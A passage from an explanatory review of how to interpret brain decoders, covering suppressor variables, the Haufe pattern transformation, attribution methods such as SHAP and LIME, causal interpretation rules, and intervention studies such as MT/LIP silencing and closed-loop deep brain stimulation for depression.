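| Cognition | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Personality | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mental health | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Patterns from 200 children agreed better than weights from about 2,600. More surprisingly, the patterns also agreed better than the feature-by-feature maps. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty pulls the predicted scores towards the average, which may make those predictions more reliable than the children's actual test scores.

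Another possible explanation is that the covariance matrix is similar in both halves, so smoothing with it makes any two maps more alike, including their errors. The comparison also involves different quantities, since the patterns are covariances and the feature-by-feature maps are t-statistics, which depend on correlations. Chen and colleagues show that agreement between halves is necessary for a correct map but doesn't guarantee one. For example, a penalty that pushed every weight to zero would make the weights perfectly reliable but uninformative.

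Weights are less reliable in smaller samples. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, predicted cognitive scores in 400 young adults. Agreement between the weights of two halves was below 0.3 for every decoder, and stayed below 0.4 even with the transformation or with 800 people. Feature-by-feature statistics were slightly more reliable than the decoders' weights. Chen and colleagues found similarly low values for patterns at that sample size. Both studies predict differences between people from one set of scans per person, where the effects are weak. An emotion decoder that compares frightening and neutral clips usually has a stronger signal, so its patterns may need less data.

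The choice between transformed weights and simple correlations often matters less than avoiding the raw weights. In *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, Li, Segel and colleagues (2024) predicted the ages of 965 adults from 55,278 connections and tested which brain networks were associated with age. The networks they found using the raw weights of a support vector decoder differed from those they found using transformed weights or simple correlations.

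### What the decoder reads and where the signal appears

The formula for a single signal contains the weights only inside the output ŝ. Two decoders that make the same predictions therefore have the same pattern, even if they use different parts of the brain. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* with two decoders that estimated a person's age from a brain scan. The researchers trained both on 2,600 people. They forced one decoder's weights to zero outside a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and the other's to zero outside one hemisphere.

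Both decoders predicted age well, with average errors within 6 percent of those of an unrestricted decoder. Their patterns looked very similar to each other and to the feature-by-feature map. The patterns did not show that each decoder had ignored large parts of the brain. Mauri and colleagues conclude that the transformation can be "highly misleading" and that researchers should not use it to explain how a decoder makes its predictions.

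Their criticism is correct if the purpose is to find out which regions a decoder uses. A researcher should then look at its weights, since a region with zero weight cannot affect the prediction. But if the question is which brain regions vary with age, two accurate decoders should give the same answer. An emotion decoder trained only on the visual cortex could have a pattern with large entries in the amygdala, a region often linked to fear, if activity there rises and falls with the decoder's output. This would show that the two regions share a signal, but not that the decoder used the amygdala or that the amygdala was needed for the prediction.

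### Accuracy, units and straight lines

Accuracy on new data is a useful but incomplete guide to whether a pattern deserves attention. Across the 36 measures that Chen and colleagues studied, those that the decoder predicted better also had more reliable patterns, with a correlation of 0.78. This relationship did not hold between types of decoder. Ordinary ridge regression predicted cognition better than kernel ridge regression (its predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the actual scores, compared with 0.16), but its patterns were slightly less reliable, at 0.68 compared with 0.75.

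The pattern's accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, consider the transformation theoretically sound but hard to apply in practice, because the covariance matrix has to be estimated from the small samples typical of brain imaging. A researcher can avoid building the whole matrix by calculating each feature's covariance with the decoder's output, but every entry in the pattern still comes from the same few scans. Even a true suppressor will seldom have an entry of exactly zero in real data, so the researcher needs a statistical test to judge whether a small entry could be due to chance.

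Patterns are based on covariances. A map of correlations can look different, because a correlation also depends on all the other variation in a feature. In the simulation with 64 channels, the signal was equally strong in both of its patches. The covariance map showed both, but the upper-left patch was barely visible in the correlation map because the distractor added so much variation there.

Covariances can mislead in the opposite situation. Suppose one electrode records a brain response with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with fear. Another records facial muscle activity with a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1. If the label has a variance of 1, the covariances are 0.8 and 2, and the muscle activity dominates the map. Haufe and colleagues regard such a map as technically correct, since the muscle activity does vary with the label, but they suggest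 also looking at correlations when large artefacts are likely. Rescaling every feature to a variance of 1 before training the decoder gives a pattern proportional to the features' correlations with the decoder's output. Studies that differ only in this step can therefore produce different maps of the same signal.

The formula also captures only linear relationships. If a voxel responds equally strongly to very pleasant and very unpleasant films but not to neutral ones, its covariance with a rating from unpleasant to pleasant can be zero, even though its activity is closely related to how emotional the film is. Non-linear decoders generally have no exact formula of this kind, but researchers can still fit a line from the output to each feature, as Chen and colleagues did for decoders built from decision trees. This line best summarizes the linear relationship between the two, but it misses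 anything the decoder predicts from combinations of features that do not individually vary with the output.

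## Do permutation tests, searchlights or attribution methods avoid the problem?

Instead of interpreting weights, researchers can shuffle a feature and measure how much accuracy falls (permutation tests), decode from one small region at a time (searchlights), or score each feature's contribution to a single prediction (attribution methods). Most of these methods also assign importance to suppressors. Searchlights avoid part of the problem, because a region that contains only suppressors cannot predict the emotion.

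### Shuffling or removing a feature

To measure *permutation importance*, a researcher shuffles only one feature's values across the clips after training and checks how much worse the decoder performs. Removal is similar, but the researcher sets the feature's weight to zero instead of shuffling its values.

In the heartbeat example, the decoder subtracts the second electrode (d) from the first (s + d). If we shuffle the second electrode's readings across clips, the decoder subtracts the heartbeat from another clip, d′, and its output becomes s + d − d′. In the table, we assume the heartbeat is normally distributed with a variance of 9.

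| Change to the data | Mean squared error | Clips classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Second electrode removed | 9 | 63% |
| Second electrode shuffled | 18 | 59% |
| First electrode removed | 10 | 50% |
| First electrode shuffled | 20 | 50% |

Measured by squared error, the second electrode is 90 percent as important as the first. This correctly reflects its usefulness, since the decoder needs both electrodes, but it does not show that the second electrode records anything about fear. Wilming and colleagues derived the general result for two features. If the first feature has a weight of 1, removing the suppressor raises the squared error by c²σ₁², where c is again the correlation between the features' noise and σ₁² is the variance of the first feature's noise. Shuffling the suppressor raises the error by twice as much. The size of the signal does not affect these increases,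 just as it does not affect the ratio of the weights.

Shuffling also creates combinations that never occur in reality, such as two electrodes that record different heartbeats at the same moment. Retraining the decoder after removing a feature avoids this, but the best decoder for the first electrode alone still classifies only 63 percent of the clips correctly. Retraining can also hide real signals. If two voxels record the same fear signal, removing either one does not lower accuracy, so both look unimportant.

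Many researchers use removal to check importance maps produced by other methods, and call a map "faithful" if accuracy drops when they remove the features it highlights. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that a map highlighting a suppressor passes this check.

### Decoding from one small region at a time

A *searchlight* is a small sphere of voxels that researchers move through the brain. At each position, they train a decoder on the voxels inside the sphere and assign its accuracy to the central voxel. *A Searchlight Factor Model Approach for Locating Shared Information in Multi-Subject fMRI* (2016) used searchlights to match segments of a film or an audiobook to brain activity. As expected, the most informative regions were the early visual cortex for the film and the early auditory cortex for the audiobook.

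The accuracy, however, describes the whole sphere, not the voxel at its centre. *On the geometric structure of fMRI searchlight-based information maps* (2012) tested what happens when only one voxel carries a signal. Every searchlight that included this voxel was informative, so the map showed a cluster the exact size and shape of the searchlight. A sphere with a radius of two voxels contains 33 voxels, and a radius of three gives 123, so a larger searchlight makes the same signal look more widespread. Accuracy also did not fade smoothly towards the edge of the cluster, so a reader could not find the informative voxel by looking for a peak.

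Suppressors can still affect the map. Two regions may carry equally strong fear signals with equally strong noise, but the searchlight will be more accurate in the region where a neighbouring voxel records the noise alone. A searchlight cannot use suppressors or signals outside its sphere, so it may miss an emotion that can be detected only by comparing distant regions.

Varoquaux and Thirion describe decoding accuracy as an "omnibus" test, meaning it tests all the variables together without showing which contribute. They add that searchlights seem worse than voxel-by-voxel tests at selecting the predictive regions. A searchlight can support the claim that a neighbourhood contains information about fear, but not that its central voxel does, or that activity there rises with fear.

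### Scores for a single prediction

Attribution methods score how much each feature contributed to one prediction, such as the label "frightening" for one scan. The simplest score is the *gradient*, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly. For a linear decoder, the gradient is the weight. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the decoder's outputs for them, and uses that model's weights as the scores. If the decoder is linear, these weights are roughly proportional to the original ones.

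*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a decoder, the researcher adds the features one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when it is added. The method needs a rule for handling features that have not been added yet, and two such rules are common.

The marginal rule fills in the missing features with values from other clips, ignoring any correlation with the known features. For a linear decoder, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the resulting score as the weight times the feature's deviation from its average. If the two electrodes read 3 and 2, the first gets a score of 3 and the second, the suppressor, gets a large negative score of −2. These scores add up to the output of 1.

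The conditional rule estimates the missing features from the known ones. With no electrode known, the prediction is 0. Knowing only the second electrode leaves it at 0, knowing only the first raises it to 0.32, and knowing both raises it to 1. The second electrode therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 0.68 if it comes second. Its average is 0.34, so it still gets about a third of the credit even though it records nothing about fear. The first electrode gets the other 0.66.

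### Tests with a known answer

Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods give to a suppressor when its noise is correlated with that of an informative feature:

| Method | What it measures | Suppressor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Weights of the decoder or of a local linear model | Not zero |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient along a path from a reference input | Not zero |
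| Permutation, removal | Loss of accuracy | Not zero |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output if the feature is set to a given value | Not zero |
| SHAP | Shapley values, with either rule | Not zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that changes the decision | Not zero |
| Marginal plot | Average output in cases where the feature has a given value | Zero |
| FIRM | How much that average varies | Zero |
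| Haufe transformation | Covariance of the feature with the output | Zero |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Patterns for each unit of a neural network | Zero |

The paper attributes the zeros to the use of correlations in the training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Shapley values with the conditional rule use those correlations too. The successful methods also relate the output to one feature at a time, so they don't measure what a suppressor adds once another feature is known. Another variant of Shapley values, which divides up the variance the decoder explains, gives the suppressor zero if the researcher uses a single decoder, but not if she retrains it for each set of features.

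*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the methods on 100 sets of 1,000 small images. Each image had 64 pixels, with the signal and distractor laid out as in the earlier simulation with 64 channels. The score was how well each method ranked pixels with a signal above pixels without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6, even when the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification. SHAP did moderately well. The Haufe transformation, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. In one example, the permutation methods gave much more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

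The distractor was almost six times as strong as the strongest signal, which favours suppression, and the researchers do not claim that their figures apply generally. They also counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the label, so a method designed to show which pixels the decoder uses will fail the test even if it works correctly.

### Should a suppressor count as important?

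Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right score depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or the data. If a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant wants to know what to change, changing a feature can help her only if the model uses it, even if the feature correlates with default. The researchers trained a model on real loan data, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal rule than with the conditional one.

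The conditional rule can give credit to a feature that the model never receives. In another example from Chen, Janizek and colleagues, a model used four measurements, not including body mass index, to predict whether people would die within five years. The conditional rule still gave body mass index a score, because it correlates with those measurements. Patterns can also give credit to a feature that the model never receives. Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that scores should be true to the model in most applications, because the purpose is usually to explain the model.

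On this view, a suppressor's score is justified. If the second electrode comes loose and reads zero, the fear decoder's accuracy drops from 100 to 63 percent. An engineer needs to know this and could not learn it from the pattern.

The critics Haufe, Wilming and colleagues agree that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, for instance to drop the rest, but they question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the heart beats more strongly, the signals at both electrodes change but the decoder's output stays the same. The output depends on the second electrode but not on the heartbeat it records, so the developer and the scientist need different answers about what the model uses.

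Even for checking a model, a list of the features it uses may not be enough. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that gives weight to a watermark. The classifier may be using the watermark as a shortcut to recognise the class, or it may be subtracting the watermark to recover the picture underneath. Attribution scores alone cannot distinguish the two, and "correcting" a classifier that only subtracts the watermark could make it less accurate for no benefit. A researcher also has to check whether the watermark is related to the label. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that the model uses and that are also related to the label.

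The two sides disagree less about science. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and they recommend scores that are true to the data for finding such genes. Finding where an emotion signal appears in the brain is the same kind of problem, so their argument gives no reason to count a suppressor as part of the signal. For this purpose they prefer the Shapley value with the conditional rule, which found more of the 40 genes than the marginal rule did but does not exclude suppressors.

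### Features that matter only together

Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that relating one feature at a time to the output can also mislead, because it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 at random and the label is their product. Neither feature is related to the label on its own, so both have a pattern entry of zero, but together they determine the label completely.

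Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to solve this with a method called PatternLocal, which calculates a separate pattern for each input:

1. Choose the input to explain, and if there are many features, merge them into larger units such as patches of an image.
2. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model that imitates the decoder near this input.
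3. Calculate the linear model's output for the training examples, giving more weight to examples close to the chosen input.
4. Divide each feature's weighted covariance with this output by the output's weighted variance, plus a small penalty that keeps the result stable.

Their demonstration has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best decoder calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At an input with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, its gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets as much weight as x₁. The local model's output is x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = s₁ + 2s₂. The distractor d cancels out, so x₃ does not covary with the output, and the pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

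This calculation assumes that the features covary near the chosen input as they do in the whole data set. If step 3 considers only very close examples, the features hardly covary, so the pattern approaches the weights and the suppressor reappears. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the size of the neighbourhood by comparing the maps with known answers, which a researcher with real brain scans does not have.

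In their first benchmark, neural networks classified images of simple shapes on a noisy background. PatternLocal was clearly the best method when the label depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes moved and rotated and neighbouring pixels shared noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than simple edge detectors, which do not use the network.

The second benchmark used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table shows how far each map's importance was from the lesions, as a share of the largest possible distance, and how much of that importance fell outside the lesions. "Top" includes only areas with a score above 0.9 out of 1.

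| Method | Distance, all areas | Distance, top | Outside lesions, all areas | Outside lesions, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.17 | 0.10 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.20 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.17 | 89% | 54% |

PatternLocal had the smallest distance only for the top areas, and even there most of its importance fell outside the lesions. Integrated gradients placed a larger share inside them, though its results varied greatly between scans. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near each input, and a feature must mean the same thing in every example. Scans aligned to a standard brain may meet the second condition, but a few hundred scans provide few close neighbours.

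Martin and Haufe use causal knowledge instead. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes raises the reading by 40 units, and so do 100 grams of carbohydrate. With ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast appears to make diabetes less likely, because it is another explanation for a high reading. The modified version, cc-Shapley, calculates what breakfast would reveal about diabetes if someone had *set* the glucose level rather than measured it. Neither breakfast nor diabetes could then explain the level, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The calculation requires knowing that breakfast and diabetes affect glucose, and not the other way round. For a brain scan, the researcher would need to know which voxels affect which others and how the emotion affects them, and generally can't learn this from recordings alone.

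## When is a feature that carries the emotion signal also a cause?

A feature is a cause of an emotion if changing the feature would change the emotion. A correct pattern shows which features rise and fall with the emotion, but some of those features may do nothing to produce it. For example, sweaty palms accompany fear, but drying someone's hands does not make them less afraid.

### Observing a feature and setting it

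In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) state this definition in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A feature X is a cause of an outcome Y if the probabilities of Y's values depend on what value X is set to from outside. They write these probabilities as P(Y | do(X = x)), where "do" means that X is set to x. The ordinary conditional probability, P(Y | X = x), instead describes cases in which X happened to have that value.

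Suppose a viewer's general arousal, h, drives both the activity of a brain region, x, and the fear she reports, r:

x = h + n

r = h + e

Here n and e are noise, and h, n and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The region's correlation with reported fear is 0.5. When we observe the region at 2, our best estimate of her arousal is 1, so we expect a fear rating of 1. If an experimenter sets the region to 2 with an electrode, her arousal doesn't change and the expected rating is 0, so the region predicts fear without causing it.

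Whether a cause counts as direct or indirect depends on which features are measured. If a film activates the visual cortex, which then activates the amygdala, the film is an indirect cause of the amygdala's activity, but it counts as a direct cause when a researcher records only the amygdala.

### Labels before and after the brain activity

If a label and a feature are statistically related, the label affects the feature, the feature affects the label, or something else affects both. The study's design determines how many of these explanations a researcher can rule out.

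In a stimulus-based design, the experimenter chooses the film before the viewer watches it, so brain activity during the film cannot have influenced the choice. If the choice is random, nothing else can have influenced both, so any association between the film and a feature means that the film affects the feature. In a response-based design, the viewer gives her rating after the activity, so the rating cannot have caused the activity. But because nobody can assign feelings at random, the activity may have caused the rating, or something else, such as arousal, may have caused both.

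The same brain signal can be an effect in one design and a candidate cause in another. The review *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) describes a study of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who had electrodes in the amygdala. A rhythm there, at 5 to 9 cycles per second, became stronger when they looked at negative images, listened to accounts of traumatic experiences, or had symptom flare-ups in daily life. The experimenters chose the images and accounts, so with a suitable comparison, the change in rhythm is an effect of them. The rhythm is only a candidate cause of the flare-ups.

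A design that uses ratings can still be stimulus-based. Horikawa and colleagues used average ratings from people who were not in the scanner, so their labels describe the videos. Using each viewer's own ratings of the same videos would have made the design response-based.

A frightening film can also have effects that are not caused by fear. Frightening clips may be darker or louder than neutral ones, and showing them in random order does not remove that difference. They may also evoke disgust, and then a pattern for fear has large entries in regions that respond to disgust. As Haufe and colleagues point out, searchlights and correlation maps have the same problem. No analysis of the data can show whether the brain naturally activates two processes together or whether they coincide only because of the stimuli an experimenter chose. Using other clips, such as disgusting scenes that frighten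 nobody, sometimes can.

### What each kind of model shows

Weichwald and colleagues test each feature in two ways. A feature is *relevant in encoding* if it varies with the label when considered on its own. It is *relevant in decoding* if the best possible decoder becomes less accurate without it. If the features and the label are jointly normally distributed and the decoder is an unpenalized least-squares fit to enough data, relevance in encoding corresponds to a nonzero pattern entry and relevance in decoding to a nonzero weight.

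The table gives the conclusions for each combination. A dash means that the researcher has not done that test.

| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | Label is a film | Label is a felt emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | Effect of the film | Possible cause |
| No | – | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| – | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| – | No | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possible cause |
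| Yes | No | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Suppressor, not an effect | Suppressor, not a cause |
| No | No | Neither effect nor suppressor | Neither cause nor suppressor |

A decoder without an encoding model, linear or not, is inconclusive in both designs. Its accuracy shows only that at least one of the features is related to the label. A searchlight uses decoders, but Weichwald and colleagues count it as an encoding analysis because it tests whether a group of voxels, taken together, is related to the label. A searchlight gives no more causal information than an encoding model.

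### Effects of a frightening film

Small diagrams show why the weights are inconclusive. The arrows run from cause to effect.

fear film → region A ← region B

Region B fluctuates on its own and drives part of region A's activity. The film does not affect B, but the decoder gives B a weight because B is a suppressor, like the second electrode in the heartbeat example.

Other researchers had called such features confounds. Weichwald and colleagues prefer to say that these features "provide brain state context", because they contain information about the brain even though they are unrelated to the film. A suppressor must either influence another measured feature or share a cause with one. A researcher who assumes there are no unmeasured common causes can conclude that it influences another feature. An earlier study used this argument to infer that gamma oscillations, a fast brain rhythm, affect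 a slower rhythm in the sensorimotor cortex.

The opposite error is to miss an effect:

fear film → visual cortex → amygdala

The film affects the amygdala only through the visual cortex, so adding the amygdala to a decoder that already uses the visual cortex does not improve its predictions. The best weight for the amygdala is therefore zero, but the pattern has nonzero entries for both regions. By comparing the pattern with the weights, a researcher can conclude that the film affects the amygdala only indirectly, which neither would show alone.

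However, a nonzero weight does not show that an effect is direct. Suppose the film affects regions A and C directly and region B only through A, and B also affects C. The decoder still gives B a nonzero weight, because subtracting B's influence from C leaves a clearer signal from the film.

### Candidate causes of felt fear

When the label is the viewer's own rating, even a correct pattern can include regions that have no influence on it:

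brain region ← arousal → rated fear

In the numerical example above, the region has a positive pattern entry, and more data would only make the researcher more certain that the entry is positive. If the study measured arousal, she could check whether the region is still related to fear among viewers who are equally aroused. She cannot check this if arousal is *hidden*, meaning that no measured feature captures it.

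The film itself can also be a common cause of brain activity and fear. A sudden movement on the screen activates motion-sensitive parts of the visual cortex and frightens the viewer. Activity in those areas then correlates with rated fear across scenes, even if it contributes nothing to the feeling. Comparing different ratings of the same scene rules out this explanation, but differences in arousal could still explain the correlation.

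A slightly larger diagram separates the problem of suppressors from the problem of causes:

region B → region A ← arousal → rated fear

If A's activity is the sum of arousal and B's activity, the equations are the same as in the heartbeat example, and the pattern correctly excludes B. But changing A would not change the viewer's fear either. The pattern shows that region A carries the signal, but we need an experiment to find out that A is not a cause.

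Real causes can also have a weight of zero. If region B affects fear only by way of region A, a decoder that has A does not need B:

region B → region A → rated fear

Weichwald and colleagues apply this reasoning to a review of emotional memory. The review took a correlation between activity in the amygdala and the hippocampus as support for the view that the amygdala improves memory by modulating the hippocampus. If this is right, amygdala activity should be related to later memory, but no longer related once hippocampal activity is known. Researchers can test both predictions, but even if both are true, the hippocampus could instead be driving both the amygdala and memory. The two results would justify only the conclusion that the amygdala is not a *direct* cause of memory, given the features measured.

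If the label is a film, the regions in a pattern are effects of the film, but if the label is felt fear, they are candidate causes. A firm conclusion about felt fear is possible only when a region is unrelated to it, in which case the region is not one of its causes. Weichwald and colleagues therefore qualify Haufe and colleagues' view that encoding models are interpretable, arguing that these models support unambiguous causal statements about relevant features only in stimulus-based designs.

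### What the rules assume

The rules rely on the assumption, called *faithfulness*, that effects do not cancel exactly. Suppose activity in one brain region makes a viewer more afraid but also triggers a second region that calms her by the same amount. Activity in the first region would then be statistically unrelated to her fear, and a researcher would wrongly rule it out as a cause. Setting the activity of both regions experimentally would show the first region's influence.

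Weichwald and colleagues argue that such exact cancellation is unlikely unless some natural mechanism favours it. Emotion may have such a mechanism, because people regulate their feelings, and regulation counteracts disturbances. Regulation rarely cancels a disturbance completely, but even near-cancellation leaves a relationship too weak for a small study to detect.

Faithfulness also fails if two features are exact copies. Suppose a film directly affects two voxels that record the same signal without noise. Either one is enough for the decoder, so the rules would wrongly classify both as indirect effects. Neighbouring voxels in fMRI are seldom exact copies, but they are often similar enough to make this a practical problem. Weichwald and colleagues note that researchers may first have to combine voxels into fewer features, which is hard to do without discarding some that matter causally.

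The amount of data matters most for negative results. To call a region irrelevant, a researcher has to treat a lack of evidence for a relationship as evidence that there is none. A larger study or a more sensitive test may later find the relationship and overturn the causal conclusion. Permutation tests, the usual way to test relevance in decoding, tend instead to find too many features relevant.

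Linear models also require all the variables to be *jointly normal*, because they test only for correlation, and a lack of correlation generally implies a lack of any relationship only under that condition. If it holds, a researcher can transform a linear decoder's weights into a pattern and apply the rules for both models. Otherwise, she needs non-linear tests, because a linear analysis can wrongly exclude a region, such as one that responds equally to very pleasant and very unpleasant films.

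Finally, the statistical tests assume that the measurements are independent and come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when a viewer is still frightened by the previous clip or becomes tired halfway through the session.

### The rules applied to an EEG experiment

Weichwald and colleagues tried their rules on EEG recordings from 18 right-handed men who were learning to make smooth reaching movements. In each trial, a man saw an empty virtual scene, which was the signal to rest. Two balls then appeared, showing the position of his arm and the target, and he had to plan the movement without starting it. The label was the instruction, rest or plan, so the design was stimulus-based. The researchers excluded one man because muscle activity contaminated his recording.

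They reduced the signals from 120 electrodes to six components, each resembling the activity of a single brain source. The features were the strength of each component's alpha rhythm (8 to 14 cycles per second) during 1.5 seconds of rest and 1.5 seconds of planning. For the encoding analysis, they used a test that also detects non-linear relationships. For decoding, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and shuffled each feature 1,000 times to see whether accuracy fell. The decoder classified between 53 and 84 percent of trials correctly, depending on the man.

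| Component | Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor cortex | Yes | Yes |
| Occipital (visual) cortex | Yes | Yes |
| Precuneus | Yes | No |
| Anterior cingulate | Yes | No |
| Border of cuneus and precuneus | Yes | No |
| Probably a source below the cortex | Yes | No |

All six components respond to the instruction. The four that are not needed for decoding are indirect effects of the instruction, and at least one of the other two must be a direct effect. Weichwald and colleagues find this consistent with the usual view that the sensorimotor and visual cortex process simple signals and that the precuneus and anterior cingulate belong to attention networks.

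The conclusion about the four indirect effects depends on negative results. The researchers treated a component as irrelevant if its group p-value was above 0.10, and the last component in the table was only just above that, at 0.126. The results also varied between people. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the sensorimotor component was relevant in decoding for 7 of the 17 men and the visual component for 9. "Direct" here means only that none of the other five components lies in between. The balls appeared on the screen with the instruction to plan, so the visual component may have responded to the balls rather than to the planning. A frightening film that looks different from a neutral one creates the same ambiguity.

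### Silencing an area that follows decisions

Researchers can test a candidate cause by controlling it. In optogenetics, for example, experimenters use light to switch nerve cells on or off and then measure behaviour. Haufe and colleagues note that the brain data change roles in such experiments. Brain activity becomes the label and behaviour becomes the data, so an encoding model has to predict behaviour from brain activity. In the terms of Weichwald and colleagues, this is again a stimulus-based design, with the light in place of the film. If the experimenter switches the cells at random and behaviour changes, the switching caused the change.

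Such experiments can give very different results from what recordings suggest. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) studied two monkeys that watched a moving pattern and reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity gradually builds up before a decision.

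Choice probability measures how closely a neuron's activity follows the monkey's choice when the stimulus stays the same. A value of 0.5 means no relationship, and 1 means that the neuron predicts every choice. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. Based on these recordings, LIP would appear to be the more important area.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one area at a time, and confirmed with electrodes next to the injection that the neurons had stopped firing.

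| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion direction | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing the area with the weak relationship made the monkeys much worse at the task, while silencing LIP, the area with the strong relationship, made no measurable difference. The drug did work in LIP, because when the monkeys could freely choose between two targets, they looked less often at the one on the side that the silenced area represents. Katz and colleagues suggest that the decision signal in LIP may be feedback from other areas or a by-product of long training. Feedback would match the diagram in which a hidden cause drives both a brain region and the response.

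However, a failed intervention does not prove that an area plays no part, because another area may be able to do the same job. Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other areas were taking over. They found no change within or across sessions, and no clear effect when they placed both targets on the side represented by the silenced area, so that the opposite hemisphere could help less. They still considered it possible that other areas do the same work in parallel.

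*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* (2022) makes this possibility more likely. It found that silencing the parietal cortex, which includes LIP, impairs decisions, but that the brain compensates for the loss. This weakens the claim that LIP is unnecessary for decisions. We still can't infer LIP's causal role from the recordings, because a choice probability of 0.70 did not show how much worse the monkeys' decisions would be without the area.

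Researchers can also combine recording and silencing to split a signal into parts. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* (2026) compared choice-related signals in the visual areas MT and V4 of four monkeys before and after silencing local neurons. The aim was to separate the part of the signal that contributes to the decision from the part that only accompanies it. Signals from different sources appeared at different frequencies.

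### Reading mood in one place and changing it in another

In deep brain stimulation for depression, for example, surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into the brain, usually all the time. A *closed-loop* device also records brain activity and stimulates only when it detects a particular signal. The device has to record from a site that reflects the patient's mood and stimulate a site that changes it, and these can be different sites.

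Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, treated a 36-year-old woman whose depression had not improved with medication or electroconvulsive therapy. For ten days, they recorded her brain activity through ten temporary electrodes while she repeatedly rated her symptoms. Gamma activity in the amygdala alone distinguished periods of severe and mild symptoms with 77 percent accuracy. They also tested stimulation at different sites. Stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area involved in reward, worked best, improving her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials.

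The permanent device therefore monitored the amygdala and stimulated the ventral striatum for six seconds whenever gamma activity crossed a threshold. It detected the signal an average of 468 times a day, but the researchers capped treatment at 300 stimulations a day, or 30 minutes. The patient's score on a 60-point depression scale fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission.

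The recordings told the researchers when to stimulate, but they had to find out where by stimulating. It would be wrong to conclude that the amygdala does not cause depression. Gamma activity there fell in both of the trials with suitable recordings in which stimulation relieved her symptoms, and not in the three in which it didn't. Scangos and colleagues write that lowering it "may be a requirement for symptom improvement". At least two diagrams fit these results:

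ventral striatum → amygdala → mood

amygdala ← ventral striatum → mood

In the first case, the treatment works through the amygdala. In the second case, amygdala activity only indicates the patient's state, and suppressing it directly would not help her. To tell which is true, researchers would have to change gamma activity in the amygdala alone, or hold it constant while stimulating the ventral striatum. They did stimulate the amygdala, which helped her less, but stimulating it is not the same as reducing its gamma activity.

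The study also had only one patient and no control group, and her clinicians sometimes knew when she was receiving stimulation. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, a set of slides from the same research group (Krystal, Chang and colleagues), shows why a comparison matters. In an earlier trial with 29 patients, 20 percent improved with constant stimulation of the ventral capsule and striatum, compared with 14 percent with sham stimulation. In a 90-patient trial of another brain site, the figures were 20 and 17 percent. Neither difference was significant. The group argues that the best site varies from person to person. That would explain these results, but it still needs a controlled test.

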